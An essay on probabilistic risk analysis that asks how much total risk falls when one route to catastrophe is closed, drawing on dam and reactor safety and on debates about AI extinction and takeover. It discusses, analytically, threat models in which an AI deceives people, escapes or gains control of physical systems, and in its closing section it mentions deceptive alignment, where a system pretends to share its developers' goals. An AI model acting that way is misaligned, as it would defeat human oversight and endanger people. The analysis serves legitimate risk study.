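# How much total risk falls when one route to catastrophe is closed

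## What it means to close one route to catastrophe

Most catastrophes can happen in more than one way. In an earthquake, a dam can slide on its foundation, lose a spillway gate, or sink until water runs over the top, and preventing one of these failures leaves the others possible. Risk analysts, who estimate the chances of bad outcomes, therefore have to ask how much safer a system becomes when one kind of failure is prevented. In recent years, people have also argued about this question in relation to artificial intelligence.

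The argument usually starts when someone describes a way advanced AI could kill a very large number of people. A sceptic looks into it and finds that the method would fail or take far too long. The reply is that an AI would have plenty of other methods.

For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had suggested that a hostile AI might kill everyone with microscopic self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal (2023) reviewed the research behind the idea. A small group of scientists worked towards such machines in the 2000s, and only one experimental team joined them. That team spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry images of its surface and switched to silicon. Titotal guessed that building tiny factories of this kind would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research,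 if it ever happened.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, replied underneath. He granted that ordinary human science would probably not achieve this soon, but he was interested in whether a million superintelligent AIs could do it in a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he wrote, they would probably have "better ways of taking over the world". He also gave what he called wild guesses of about 50% that some very powerful nanofactory would appear and about 5% that it would consist of diamond-like material. On those numbers, a perfect refutation of the diamond version alone would remove at most 5 of the 50 percentage points.

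Sceptics find this sort of reply frustrating. Hickey's LessWrong post *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* complains that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists possibilities that all end in extinction, so that if you cut off one road "a new one will pop up". *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) objects that people who predict extinction assume a hostile superintelligence would have "thousands of ways" to cause it, then spend two or three vague paragraphs on the killing itself. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the related complaint that the theory behind the predictions yields no testable claims about current AI systems.

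Others think the sceptics have the problem backwards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), wrote that most possible outcomes of artificial general intelligence are ruinous and only a narrow range leads to survival. A "disjunctive" argument has the form "A or B or C", where any one of them is enough. Richard Kennaway replied to Hickey that an aeroplane engineer who prevents a fatal defect in one place knows there could be another elsewhere, and that nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable for that reason.

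I think the aeroplane answer is fair as far as it goes, but neither it nor the complaint settles much without probabilities.

Two routes to catastrophe can carry far more total risk than a thousand, since a thousand independent routes with a chance of one in 100,000 each add up to only about 1%.

### Route, total risk and marginal value

A route is a distinct way a catastrophe could happen. How finely to divide routes is partly a choice. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, and each contains many narrower ones. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, advises analysts to work with classes of failure scenarios, because every added detail multiplies the scenarios until there are too many to handle.

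Total risk is the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe in a stated period. The period matters because 10% over a year is a much higher rate of risk than 10% over a decade. Total risk doesn't count how many routes lead to catastrophe, which makes sense only if the first catastrophe does most of the damage. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* defends this assumption for existential catastrophes, those that permanently destroy humanity's potential, arguing that they differ little in badness compared with how far each falls short of a good future. The assumption is weaker for smaller disasters, because two floods are worse than one.

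The marginal value of closing a route is the total risk before closing it minus the total risk after.

Suppose the routes are independent, meaning that the success of one leaves the chances of the others unchanged. Catastrophe then fails to happen only if every route fails, and the chances of failure multiply. With routes of probability p1, p2 and so on:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...

If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that neither does, so the total risk is 19%. Closing one route lowers the total to 10%, a reduction of 9 percentage points. The reduction is less than 10 points because in 1% of cases both routes would have led to catastrophe, and closing only one doesn't prevent it. Closing the second route as well removes the remaining 10 points.

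The same reasoning gives a general rule for independent routes. The marginal value of closing the first is

p1 × (1 − p2)(1 − p3)...

which is the chance that this route would have succeeded and all the others would have failed. If a measure only weakens the route, the reduction in its probability takes the place of p1.

Dam engineers routinely use the formula for total risk. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019), a guidance chapter from the US agency that runs many federal dams, applies it to three ways an earthquake could breach a dam, with probabilities of 30%, 10% and 20%. Adding these gives 60%, while the formula gives 49.6%. The agency treats 49.6% as an upper limit, because the total is lower when routes tend to occur together.

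The marginal value of closing a route can also be negative, because some measures against one AI scenario may make another worse, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out. For example, restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted parties might keep them from terrorists but also help a small group concentrate power.

### Closing a route and refuting one

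Kennaway's engineer closes a route to catastrophe by repairing a real defect, so that it can no longer bring the aeroplane down. titotal instead set out to refute a route, by showing that it would not have worked in the first place.

Closing a route to catastrophe reduces the danger itself, whereas refuting one only corrects an estimate that was too high. Both remove a number from the list of risks, but closing a route usually costs money and needs upkeep. A refutation holds only as long as its assumptions do. For example, titotal's figure of 60 years assumed the current rate of research, an assumption that Kokotajlo rejected.

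Opponents also respond differently to a defence than to a refutation. An attacker who meets a new defence has a reason to look for another way in. A refutation adds no new obstacle, though an attacker who reads it may avoid a dead end. A refutation may also be evidence about the remaining routes, if they depend on the same mistake. titotal's readers disagreed about that. One, a materials scientist by training, expected other AI threats to run into similar engineering trouble, while Kokotajlo thought the failure of one amateur guess was very little evidence.

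### Why closing one route may do little

The simplest reason that closing one route may barely reduce total risk is that another route would probably have led to catastrophe anyway. A car with a flat battery and an empty tank still won't start after the battery is charged. In the formula, the reduction shrinks as the other probabilities rise. If the remaining routes together carry a 90% risk, closing an independent 10% route lowers the total by only one percentage point, from 91% to 90%. Soares, who puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, should on this arithmetic expect little from closing any single independent route. A sceptic who puts the remaining risk at 2% should expect a reduction of nearly ten points. The two can agree on the calculation but disagree about the value of closing the route because they disagree about the risk from the others.

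When all the probabilities are small, this reason matters very little. If two independent routes have probabilities of 2% and 8%, closing the 2% route lowers total risk by 1.84 percentage points out of a possible 2.

People are bad at judging how much closing one route helps when the probabilities of catastrophe are large. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two dangers that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving, which makes a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 40% to 80% brings that to 3.2%, while raising the 4% to just 9% brings it to 3.6%, so the five-point improvement helps more than the forty-point one. In the paper's first experiment, 783 people each divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters, over several rounds, aiming to prevent all three. On average they spread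 the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. This suggests that intuition is a poor guide here, though the participants were members of the American public working through simplified problems, so the result is weak evidence of how professionals would do.

Closing one route may also do little because all the routes depend on a shared precondition that remains in place. Suppose a house beside a river has two doors, each with a 10% chance of letting in a flood over the next decade. If the doors flooded independently, the total risk would be 19%, and sandbagging the front door would cut it by 9 points. But both doors flood on the same days, when the river is high, so the total risk is 10% with or without the sandbags. A flood bank along the river would protect both doors.

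Paté-Cornell treats floods and earthquakes as outside events that strike every part of a system together, and warns that analysts who assume independence can be badly wrong. The Bureau of Reclamation gives the example of a dam that a very rare earthquake could breach in two ways. If the earthquake strikes, the embankment has a 50% chance of failing and the concrete section has a 90% chance, and the chance of at least one breach is 95%. A perfect repair of the embankment lowers that to 90%. An analyst who treated the two failures as unrelated, each with its own tiny yearly probability, would overestimate the risk reduction from the repair about tenfold.

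The last reason is that the attacker switches to another route. A burglar who finds a new lock on the front door tries the kitchen window instead. This is called substitution, or displacement in criminology. Suppose there are two routes at 10%, and closing the first pushes the second up to 15%. The total falls from 19% to 15%, a gain of 4 points instead of the 9 predicted by the formula. If the second rises to 19%, there is no gain. In AI, attackers could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios notes that some developers give these models away, and that they could help bad actors whatever safeguards other companies build.

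The flat battery and the river would make a single repair fail even if nobody reacted to it. Substitution happens only when someone notices the closed route, still wants the outcome and can use another route. We can therefore learn a good deal about overlap and shared preconditions from engineering and probability, but to find out how often people switch, we have to look at what they did when somebody blocked them.

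### The order of the work

To find out what closing a route is worth, an analyst can take the steps in this order:

1. List the routes, and find what they share.
2. Add up the total risk, allowing for routes that depend on the same thing.
3. Take one route out, add up the risk again and subtract. The difference is the marginal value if nobody reacts.
4. Estimate how many of the blocked attempts would reappear on other routes, and correct the marginal value for them. The best-documented cases are terrorists who changed methods and criminals who moved when the police or a new lock got in their way.
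5. Ask whether the attacker at hand resembles those cases. A person who uses AI to attack may be much like them, and an AI system that seeks control may be much less so.
6. Only then turn to refutations, and ask how far each one should lower the total, including whatever it teaches about the routes that remain.

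## Listing the routes and finding what they share

Before listing the routes to a catastrophe, an analyst has to define the catastrophe. Axios points out that when people give their odds of AI "doom", some mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. A nuclear war could cause a collapse and still leave millions of people alive, so it belongs on a list of routes to collapse but perhaps not on a list of routes to extinction.

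The analyst then lists every route to the catastrophe and each route's preconditions, which are the things that must be in place for it to work. The result is easiest to draw as a tree, with the catastrophe at the top, the routes below it and the preconditions at the bottom.

The branches of the tree join in two ways. To burgle a house, a thief has to know that the owners are away and has to get inside, so those conditions join with an "and". The thief can get inside through the door or a window, so those join with an "or". A house-sitter prevents the burglary whichever way the thief planned to get in.

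According to the EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster that needs several conditions at once (an "and" join) is no more likely than the least likely of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions would cause (an "or" join) is at least as likely as the most likely of them. People who find AI catastrophe improbable tend to focus on the "and" joins and people who expect it on the "or" joins, but most realistic trees have both.

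### RAND's three routes to extinction

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, a US research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which goes through this exercise for human extinction. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

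Vermeer described the team's work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

Nuclear war failed the test. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thought the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

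The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer still calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, and sees communities that would isolate themselves as the main obstacle to extinction. In a passage of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team writes that it couldn't determine whether extinction was likely but couldn't rule it out.

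Climate change was the most troubling of the three. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make large quantities of far more potent greenhouse gases, which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The authors called deliberate heating with such gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they said it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in it.

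RAND ruled out one route to extinction, left one open and found one that would work if somebody managed to carry it out. The nuclear scenario it ruled out as a cause of extinction would still be the worst disaster in history.

### What the three routes have in common

The report lists four things an AI would need for any of the three routes, and this list is the part that matters most for a tree. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

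That makes them shared preconditions, and a little logic shows why this matters. Write "shared" for the four requirements together, and "nuclear", "pathogen" and "gases" for whatever else each route needs. Then

(shared and nuclear) or (shared and pathogen) or (shared and gases) = shared and (nuclear or pathogen or gases)

The four requirements look like details of three separate stories on the left, while on the right they appear above the choice of weapon. An AI that lacks any one of them has no route. Better pandemic surveillance, however, would leave the gases available.

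A requirement is common to all the routes only if none of them would work without it. The table applies this test to the four requirements.

| Requirement | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Potent gases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective of extinction | Needed | Needed | Needed, since nobody would make so much by accident |
| Control of physical systems | Launch systems | Laboratories, plus robots or human helpers | Chemical plants |
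| Persuading or deceiving people | Leaders and officers | Helpers and health authorities | Anyone monitoring the atmosphere or the factories |
| Surviving without humans | Needed to finish off the survivors | Needed to reach isolated communities | Doubtful once the gas is in the air |

The bottom right cell is a weak point. The Sociable's summary of the report lists large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective itself as the minimum requirements for the geoengineering route, but not survival without humans. If the gases go on heating the planet for centuries, an AI that released enough of them might not have to outlive its operators. RAND could reply that society would start to break down before the AI had made enough gas, and that the AI would then have to make the rest without people. Either way, the fourth requirement seems better supported for pathogens than for gases.

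The second row, "control of physical systems", appears in every column, but a missile base and a chemical plant have different owners, locks and alarms, so guarding the missiles doesn't protect the plant. A precondition is most useful to a defender when a single measure could remove it everywhere. The objective of causing extinction comes closest to that, because an AI without it won't deliberately use any of the three routes.

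This also explains Vermeer's advice to have fewer nuclear weapons, restrict globe-heating chemicals and improve pandemic surveillance. People can start wars and release diseases without AI, and the same measures protect against those dangers too. They therefore reduce more risk than they appear to on the tree for AI alone, where each acts on one route.

### When a second route is only a variant

RAND describes three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately build AI into its nuclear decision-making, an AI could deceive the people authorized to launch, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission. These can be counted as three routes or as one, depending on the question being asked.

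These are variants of a single route to extinction, because they all end in the same nuclear war, which according to RAND would leave survivors however it began. They are separate routes to nuclear war, though, since keeping AI out of nuclear decisions would prevent the government's mistake but wouldn't stop forged radar data from fooling a general.

Two candidate routes should be listed separately only if some realistic measure would stop one and leave the other open. Preventing anyone from building self-copying machines would stop both the diamond nanomachines that titotal examined and other kinds of nanofactory, so they count as one route against that defence. Discovering that diamond is too hard to work with would rule out only the diamond machines, so in that case they count as separate routes.

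Routes can also start separately near the bottom of the tree and meet near the top. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six risks as chains from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the chain for biological weapons, a malicious person uses an AI design tool to make and release a pathogen. In the chain for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes the bioweapons itself and builds drones. Restricting who may use the design tool would obstruct the malicious person but might not hinder the AI. Vaccines and air filtration would work against the pathogens in both chains.

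Chin separates the six risks in another way, so that each differs from the others on at least one of seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether humans or AIs cause it. This is a sensible way to cover a wide field, but it is less helpful for deciding how useful a defence is. Chin's weapons and cyberattack categories differ only in who carries out the attack, yet the defences against them can be as different as a vaccine and a software patch.

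### Extinction or loss of control

A month after the RAND report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a response with two main objections.

One objection was that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. The group argued that choosing three methods in advance means predicting the plans of something far cleverer than the people choosing. A reader answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name a method RAND had missed.

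The objection is right about the list but does less damage to the four requirements. Ruling out three methods would tell us little about a fourth, but some of RAND's requirements come from the nature of extinction more than from the weapon. People live almost everywhere, so most methods would leave some alive, and an AI trying to kill the survivors would need to keep functioning after the power stations lost their staff. An unlisted method would face the same difficulty unless it killed everyone at nearly the same time or kept working by itself, as the gases might. The reader can reasonably ask for an example as evidence, but it is possible to doubt that there are only three methods without naming a fourth.

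The group's other, more fundamental objection was that RAND should have asked about loss of control, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argued that once an AI was in charge, it could cause extinction by any means it liked, with no need to hurry.

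Rotterdam is a lopsided example, since a German army had already invaded the Netherlands and could have bombed more cities. An AI would need some comparable threat, or enough influence that it didn't need one. Still, the objection changes the tree a great deal. An AI that wants control doesn't need the objective of causing extinction, only some objective that human control gets in the way of. It doesn't need to survive without maintainers either, because the maintainers would still be alive and could be made to work. Control of physical systems becomes easier to obtain, since the AI could hire people or persuade them. (Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how well defences would hold up against such an AI.)

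Of RAND's four requirements for extermination, only the ability to persuade or deceive applies more or less unchanged to AI takeover. RAND's work is good evidence that direct extermination would be hard, but much weaker evidence that takeover would be. Applying all four requirements to takeover would overestimate the number of obstacles.

### Crucial capabilities

Some preconditions look shared only because the list of routes is too short. In the best-known argument about AI takeover, an AI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would let it take over the world. If that were the only route, takeover would require superintelligence, and anyone who thought superintelligence impossible could dismiss the risk.

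Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, considered an AI that had only the abilities needed for a takeover. Such an AI might be dangerous even if it were poor at most things. He called these abilities crucial capabilities and gave social manipulation, cyberwarfare, biological warfare and "something else" as examples. This replaces the single requirement of superintelligence with several alternatives, so ruling out superintelligence no longer rules out the rest.

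How much of a crucial capability is dangerous depends on how well the other side can defend itself. A given level of skill in biological warfare is a bigger threat to a world with poor defences against disease. Sotala also notes that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal, so in some positions very little capability is enough.

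He treats escape in the same way. Secure confinement would not defend against every route, because an AI may not have to break out of its developers' control, though many discussions assume it does. Developers might release it because they want to keep up with competitors, trust it, think it deserves freedom, or are desperate. An AI could even be in charge while still confined, if it advised a company and had never been wrong, and no employee dared to overrule it.

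RAND found preconditions that several routes shared, and Sotala found alternatives to preconditions that others had taken for granted. An analyst drawing a tree should do both, first finding the shared preconditions and then looking for ways around them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes four mechanisms. An AI's goals may diverge from what people intended, people may misuse it, an organisation may run it badly, or competition may push it into use too early. The paper gives a formula for each mechanism. All four formulas include the AI's capability, its access to the outside world and the weakness of safeguards, but only the formula for an AI whose goals have diverged includes autonomy, persistence and strategic skill.

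On this scheme, limiting an AI's autonomy would do much less to prevent misuse than to prevent an AI from acting for itself. Better evaluation and monitoring might help with all four mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers and warn against treating the factors as strictly necessary. An AI without direct access to machinery can still do harm if a person acts on its advice. Removing a factor that only makes a route easier weakens the route but doesn't close it.

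### Routes nobody has listed

*Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, covers eight weapons technologies that AI might enhance. They include cyberattacks, autonomous drones, nanoweapons and orbital weapons, none of which is among RAND's three routes. The potent gases on RAND's list are not among the eight. These gaps suggest that a third team would find routes missing from both lists.

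Future technology widens the gap between the routes on a list and the routes that exist. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that the science of the last century made nuclear bombs possible and that further breakthroughs will probably allow more devastating weapons. A careful list written in 1925 would very likely have left out nuclear bombs.

Sotala's "something else" is the honest solution, provided it gets its own probability. Leaving it blank in effect sets it to zero. Raising it whenever somebody refutes a listed route makes the total immune to evidence, the fault Hickey complained of. It helps to fix the number before looking at refutations, and to ask which of the shared preconditions an unknown route would probably need. If it would need an AI with hostile goals, work on preventing such goals protects against it even though nobody can describe the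 route.

### Counting the same route several times

The opposite mistake is to count one route several times. Sotala's table of alternatives lists nine sources of dangerous capability, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, two levels of strategic advantage, and either one AI or several. Multiplying these gives 324 combinations. If each had a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe and all were independent, the total risk would be about 96%. If the analyst listed only the nine sources of capability, again at 1% each, the total would be under 9%.

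Those two figures differ only because the calculation wrongly gives every combination its own 1%. Dividing a route into smaller ones should also divide its probability among them.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala described four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage and noted that they weren't mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had slowly acquired great power could also find a way to become much more capable. Adding the probabilities of the two scenarios would count that future twice, and correcting for such overlaps is a large part of calculating total risk from a tree.

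### Why longer lists seem likelier

Even someone who avoids both mistakes has to estimate probabilities, and the length of a list affects those estimates. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Spelling out what a description contains, which they called unpacking, makes the event seem more likely.

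A list of ten routes to AI catastrophe can therefore raise a reader's estimate of the risk without telling the reader anything new. Tversky and Koehler also found that dividing the alternative into specific possibilities lowers the estimate. A sceptic can use this effect by listing ten ways humanity might come through safely, although writers on AI risk have produced many more stories of destruction than of survival.

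Unpacking can make people more accurate. Someone who had never thought of geoengineering learns of it from the list, and may be right to worry more. When people give different estimates for the long and short descriptions, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

The analyst can estimate the total risk before looking at the routes, then again route by route, and treat a large gap between the two answers as a warning. The analyst can also list the ways to survive in as much detail as the routes to catastrophe. Tversky and Koehler found that the estimates for the parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people judged frequencies, so it may help to ask in how many of a thousand similar decades each route would lead to catastrophe. This change of wording may help less for events without a track record than it did in the experiments.

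## Adding up the risk when routes depend on the same thing

Suppose two routes to a catastrophe each have a 30% chance of succeeding over the next decade. The total risk could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how likely it is that both would succeed.

Two routes to catastrophe might each succeed in 30 of 100 possible decades. If they never succeed in the same decade, 60 decades end in catastrophe. If they are independent, the second succeeds in 30% of the 30 decades in which the first does. Both then succeed in 9 decades, so 60 − 9 = 51 end in catastrophe. If they always succeed together, 30 decades end in catastrophe.

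| How the routes are related | Decades in which both succeed | Total risk | Total risk with one route closed | Gain from closing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never succeed together | 0 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Independent | 9 | 51% | 30% | 21 points |
| Often succeed together | 18 | 42% | 30% | 12 points |
| Always succeed together | 30 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

Closing one route leaves a risk of 30% in every row, because the other route is still open. The rows differ only in the total risk before the closure. When the routes are positively correlated, meaning they succeed together more often than independent routes would, the total risk starts lower, so closing one route reduces it by less.

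For any two routes,

total risk = p1 + p2 − (chance that both succeed)

and the marginal value of closing the first is

p1 × (chance that the second would fail, given that the first would succeed)

An analyst can use the second formula without knowing why the routes are related. They only need to estimate how often the other route would fail in futures where the first one works.

However the routes are related, the total risk is at least the probability of the likeliest route and at most the sum of all their probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is larger). These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For routes at 2% and 8%, the total must lie between 8% and 10%, so the relationship between them makes little difference. For ten routes at 5% each, the total could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and it is about 40% if the routes are independent. Correlation therefore matters most for long lists of routes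 with similar probabilities, which is what people usually have in mind when they say an AI would have many ways to cause a catastrophe.

The Bureau of Reclamation uses the total from the formula for independent routes as an upper limit. That limit would be wrong for routes that make each other less likely, because their total risk can be higher.

### Three routes that need the same capability

Routes A, B and D all need the same capability, C. Suppose C has a 20% chance of arising in the next decade. If it does, A succeeds with probability 0.5, B with 0.4 and D with 0.3, independently of one another. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

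The first step is to assume that the capability exists. All three routes then fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.79. The capability itself has only a 20% chance of arising, so

total risk = 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.158

An analyst who overlooked the capability might start from the routes' separate probabilities. These are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.06 for D, and all three are correct. But the independent formula then gives

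1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94) = 0.222

which is 40% too high. It is also impossible, since no route can work without the capability and the capability has only a 20% chance of arising.

The two calculations differ because successes tend to fall in the same decades. In 1,000 such decades, the capability would arise in about 200. No route would succeed in 42 of those, exactly one would in 88, two would in 58 and all three would in 12. That makes 240 successes in 158 decades. If the routes were independent, the same 240 successes would fall in 222 decades.

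The error grows as the list gets longer. Suppose we add ten more routes like D, each needing the capability and each with a 30% chance once it exists. The total risk rises from 15.8% to 19.9%, while the independent formula gives 58%. However many such routes we add, the total can never pass 20%, the chance that the capability exists. Even if an AI would have a thousand ways to kill everyone, we can infer very little about the total risk from that number if they all depend on the same capability.

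Once the capability has arrived, however, the ten extra routes would raise the total risk from 79% to more than 99%. The long list will therefore reasonably alarm someone who expects the capability to arrive soon, but seem irrelevant to someone who doubts that it ever will.

The routes in the example are correlated even though they don't affect one another. Before anyone knows whether the capability will arise, B has an 8% chance. If A turned out to work, the capability would have to exist, and B's chance would be 40%. (News that A had failed would lower B's chance, though by much less.)

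The example also assumes that A, B and D share only the capability. Real routes may share other things, such as a motive or a weak police force. Capabilities also come in degrees. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in a weak form, which gives the three routes chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, or in a strong form, which gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is 49.6% with the weak form and 94% with the strong one. The average of those two chances is 71.8%, so the total risk falls from 15.8% to 14.4%. Anything else the routes share would have a similar effect, but it could not bring the total below 10%, the probability of A alone.

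### Common-cause failure

The calculation for A, B and D works because the analyst knows what they share and can give it a probability. Engineers often can't do this. They may know that two pumps came from the same factory and have the same maintenance crew, but be unable to list every mistake the factory or crew could make.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for half a century, because a reactor's safety depends on spare equipment. Two cooling pumps are much safer than one only if they don't break down together. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credits the nuclear industry with leading the development of methods for analyzing such failures and dates the first guideline to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

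In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables two or more items. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which is why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which is why several items were exposed to the same cause. He writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff or location. For example, two pressure sensors may each break independently, but both will miss a dangerous pressure if one technician has miscalibrated them or if solids have plugged the pipe connection they share.

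Engineers model each shared cause they can name as a separate event, as the example of A, B and D does with the capability. When there are too many to name, they combine the rest into a single number. The simplest such number is the beta factor, the share of an item's failures that come from a common cause.

Take two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, and suppose that a tenth of those failures are shared. Each safeguard then has a 0.1% chance of failing from a common cause, which disables the other one too, and a 0.9% chance of failing by itself. Both fail if the common cause strikes or if the two separate failures happen to coincide:

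0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 0.11%

If all the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail together 0.01% of the time. The small overlap from the common cause makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely and accounts for more than nine in ten joint failures. A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because the common cause disables all three. With independent failures, a third would cut the risk to one in a million, but here the total stays at about 0.1%.

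A tenth is at the high end of what engineers assume for industrial equipment. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. According to Rausand, the answers give a beta factor between 1% and 10% for sensors. Even a beta factor of 1% would about double the chance that both safeguards fail together, from 0.01% to about 0.02%.

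The model is crude because it assumes a common cause disables either every item or none, so it can't represent a cause that disables two pumps of four. Rausand also points out that people using the model hold each safeguard's total failure rate fixed when the shared fraction changes. Suppose the operator gives the two safeguards to different maintenance crews, and the shared fraction of failures drops from a tenth to a twentieth. With each safeguard's failure rate still at 1%, the model counts the failures that are no longer shared as independent ones, as if using separate crews had caused new breakdowns. In reality, each safeguard would probably fail a little less often.

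Nuclear regulators now mostly use more detailed versions. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the alpha-factor model, which uses past failures to estimate how often exactly two items fail together, exactly three, and so on. Among pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failures to start affect both pumps, compared with about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris.

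Those estimates rely on records of real breakdowns, which are becoming rarer. US reactors had 32.8 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Ma and colleagues warn that this decline will make estimates harder to produce. AI catastrophes have no such record, so a beta factor for them would be a guess.

Using different kinds of equipment reduces shared failures only as far as the equipment differs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a 1998 event at a plant where some backup pumps were driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines. Both kinds failed because the packing that seals the pumps failed. The report nevertheless advises against modelling such shared parts explicitly, since there are too few cases to give a trustworthy number, and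 treats them as an uncertainty instead. It also warns against putting the same generator into several overlapping groups, which counts its shared failures more than once and makes the plant look more dangerous than it is.

### Correlated routes and correlated defences

Shared causes made the reactor's safeguards less reliable, but in the example of A, B and D, a shared capability lowered the total risk. The effects differ because an attacker needs only one route to succeed, whereas layered defences protect people as long as one of them holds.

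The same two safeguards can illustrate both effects. If both guard a single route, harm follows only if both fail, but if each guards a separate route, harm follows if either fails.

| Arrangement | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if a tenth of failures are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both safeguards on one route | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| One safeguard on each of two routes | 1.99% | 1.89% |

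The shared failures raise the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point in the top row and lower it by about the same amount in the bottom row. But for stacked defences the risk becomes eleven times as high, while for separate routes it falls by a twentieth. Ignoring correlation is therefore usually a worse mistake when judging defences than when adding up a few unlikely routes.

If one safeguard could cover both routes, the risk would be 1%, lower than with a separate safeguard on each. When it failed, both routes would open, but that is no worse for total risk than one route opening. If both safeguards covered both routes, the risk would drop to between 0.01% and 0.11%, depending on how much the safeguards had in common.

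Correlation among routes lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it doesn't lower the average number of catastrophes. For smaller disasters, where two are worse than one, that number also matters, as does the chance that several strike together. A, B and D all succeed in 12 decades, but would do so much less often if the routes were independent.

### Safeguards for AI that fail together

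AI developers often describe their safety work as defence in depth, meaning several imperfect layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much the layers have in common. They start by comparing one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. Using all ten leaves a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% if they always fail together.

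The beta factor is the fraction of each technique's failures that are shared by all of them, so it covers the cases between fully independent and fully shared failures. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and only a tenth of those failures are shared, all ten fail together about 1% of the time. Using all ten would then be no better than using the single technique that fails 1% of the time.

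Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Two of these conditions are a sudden jump in AI abilities and deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals so that they will release it or leave it unchanged.

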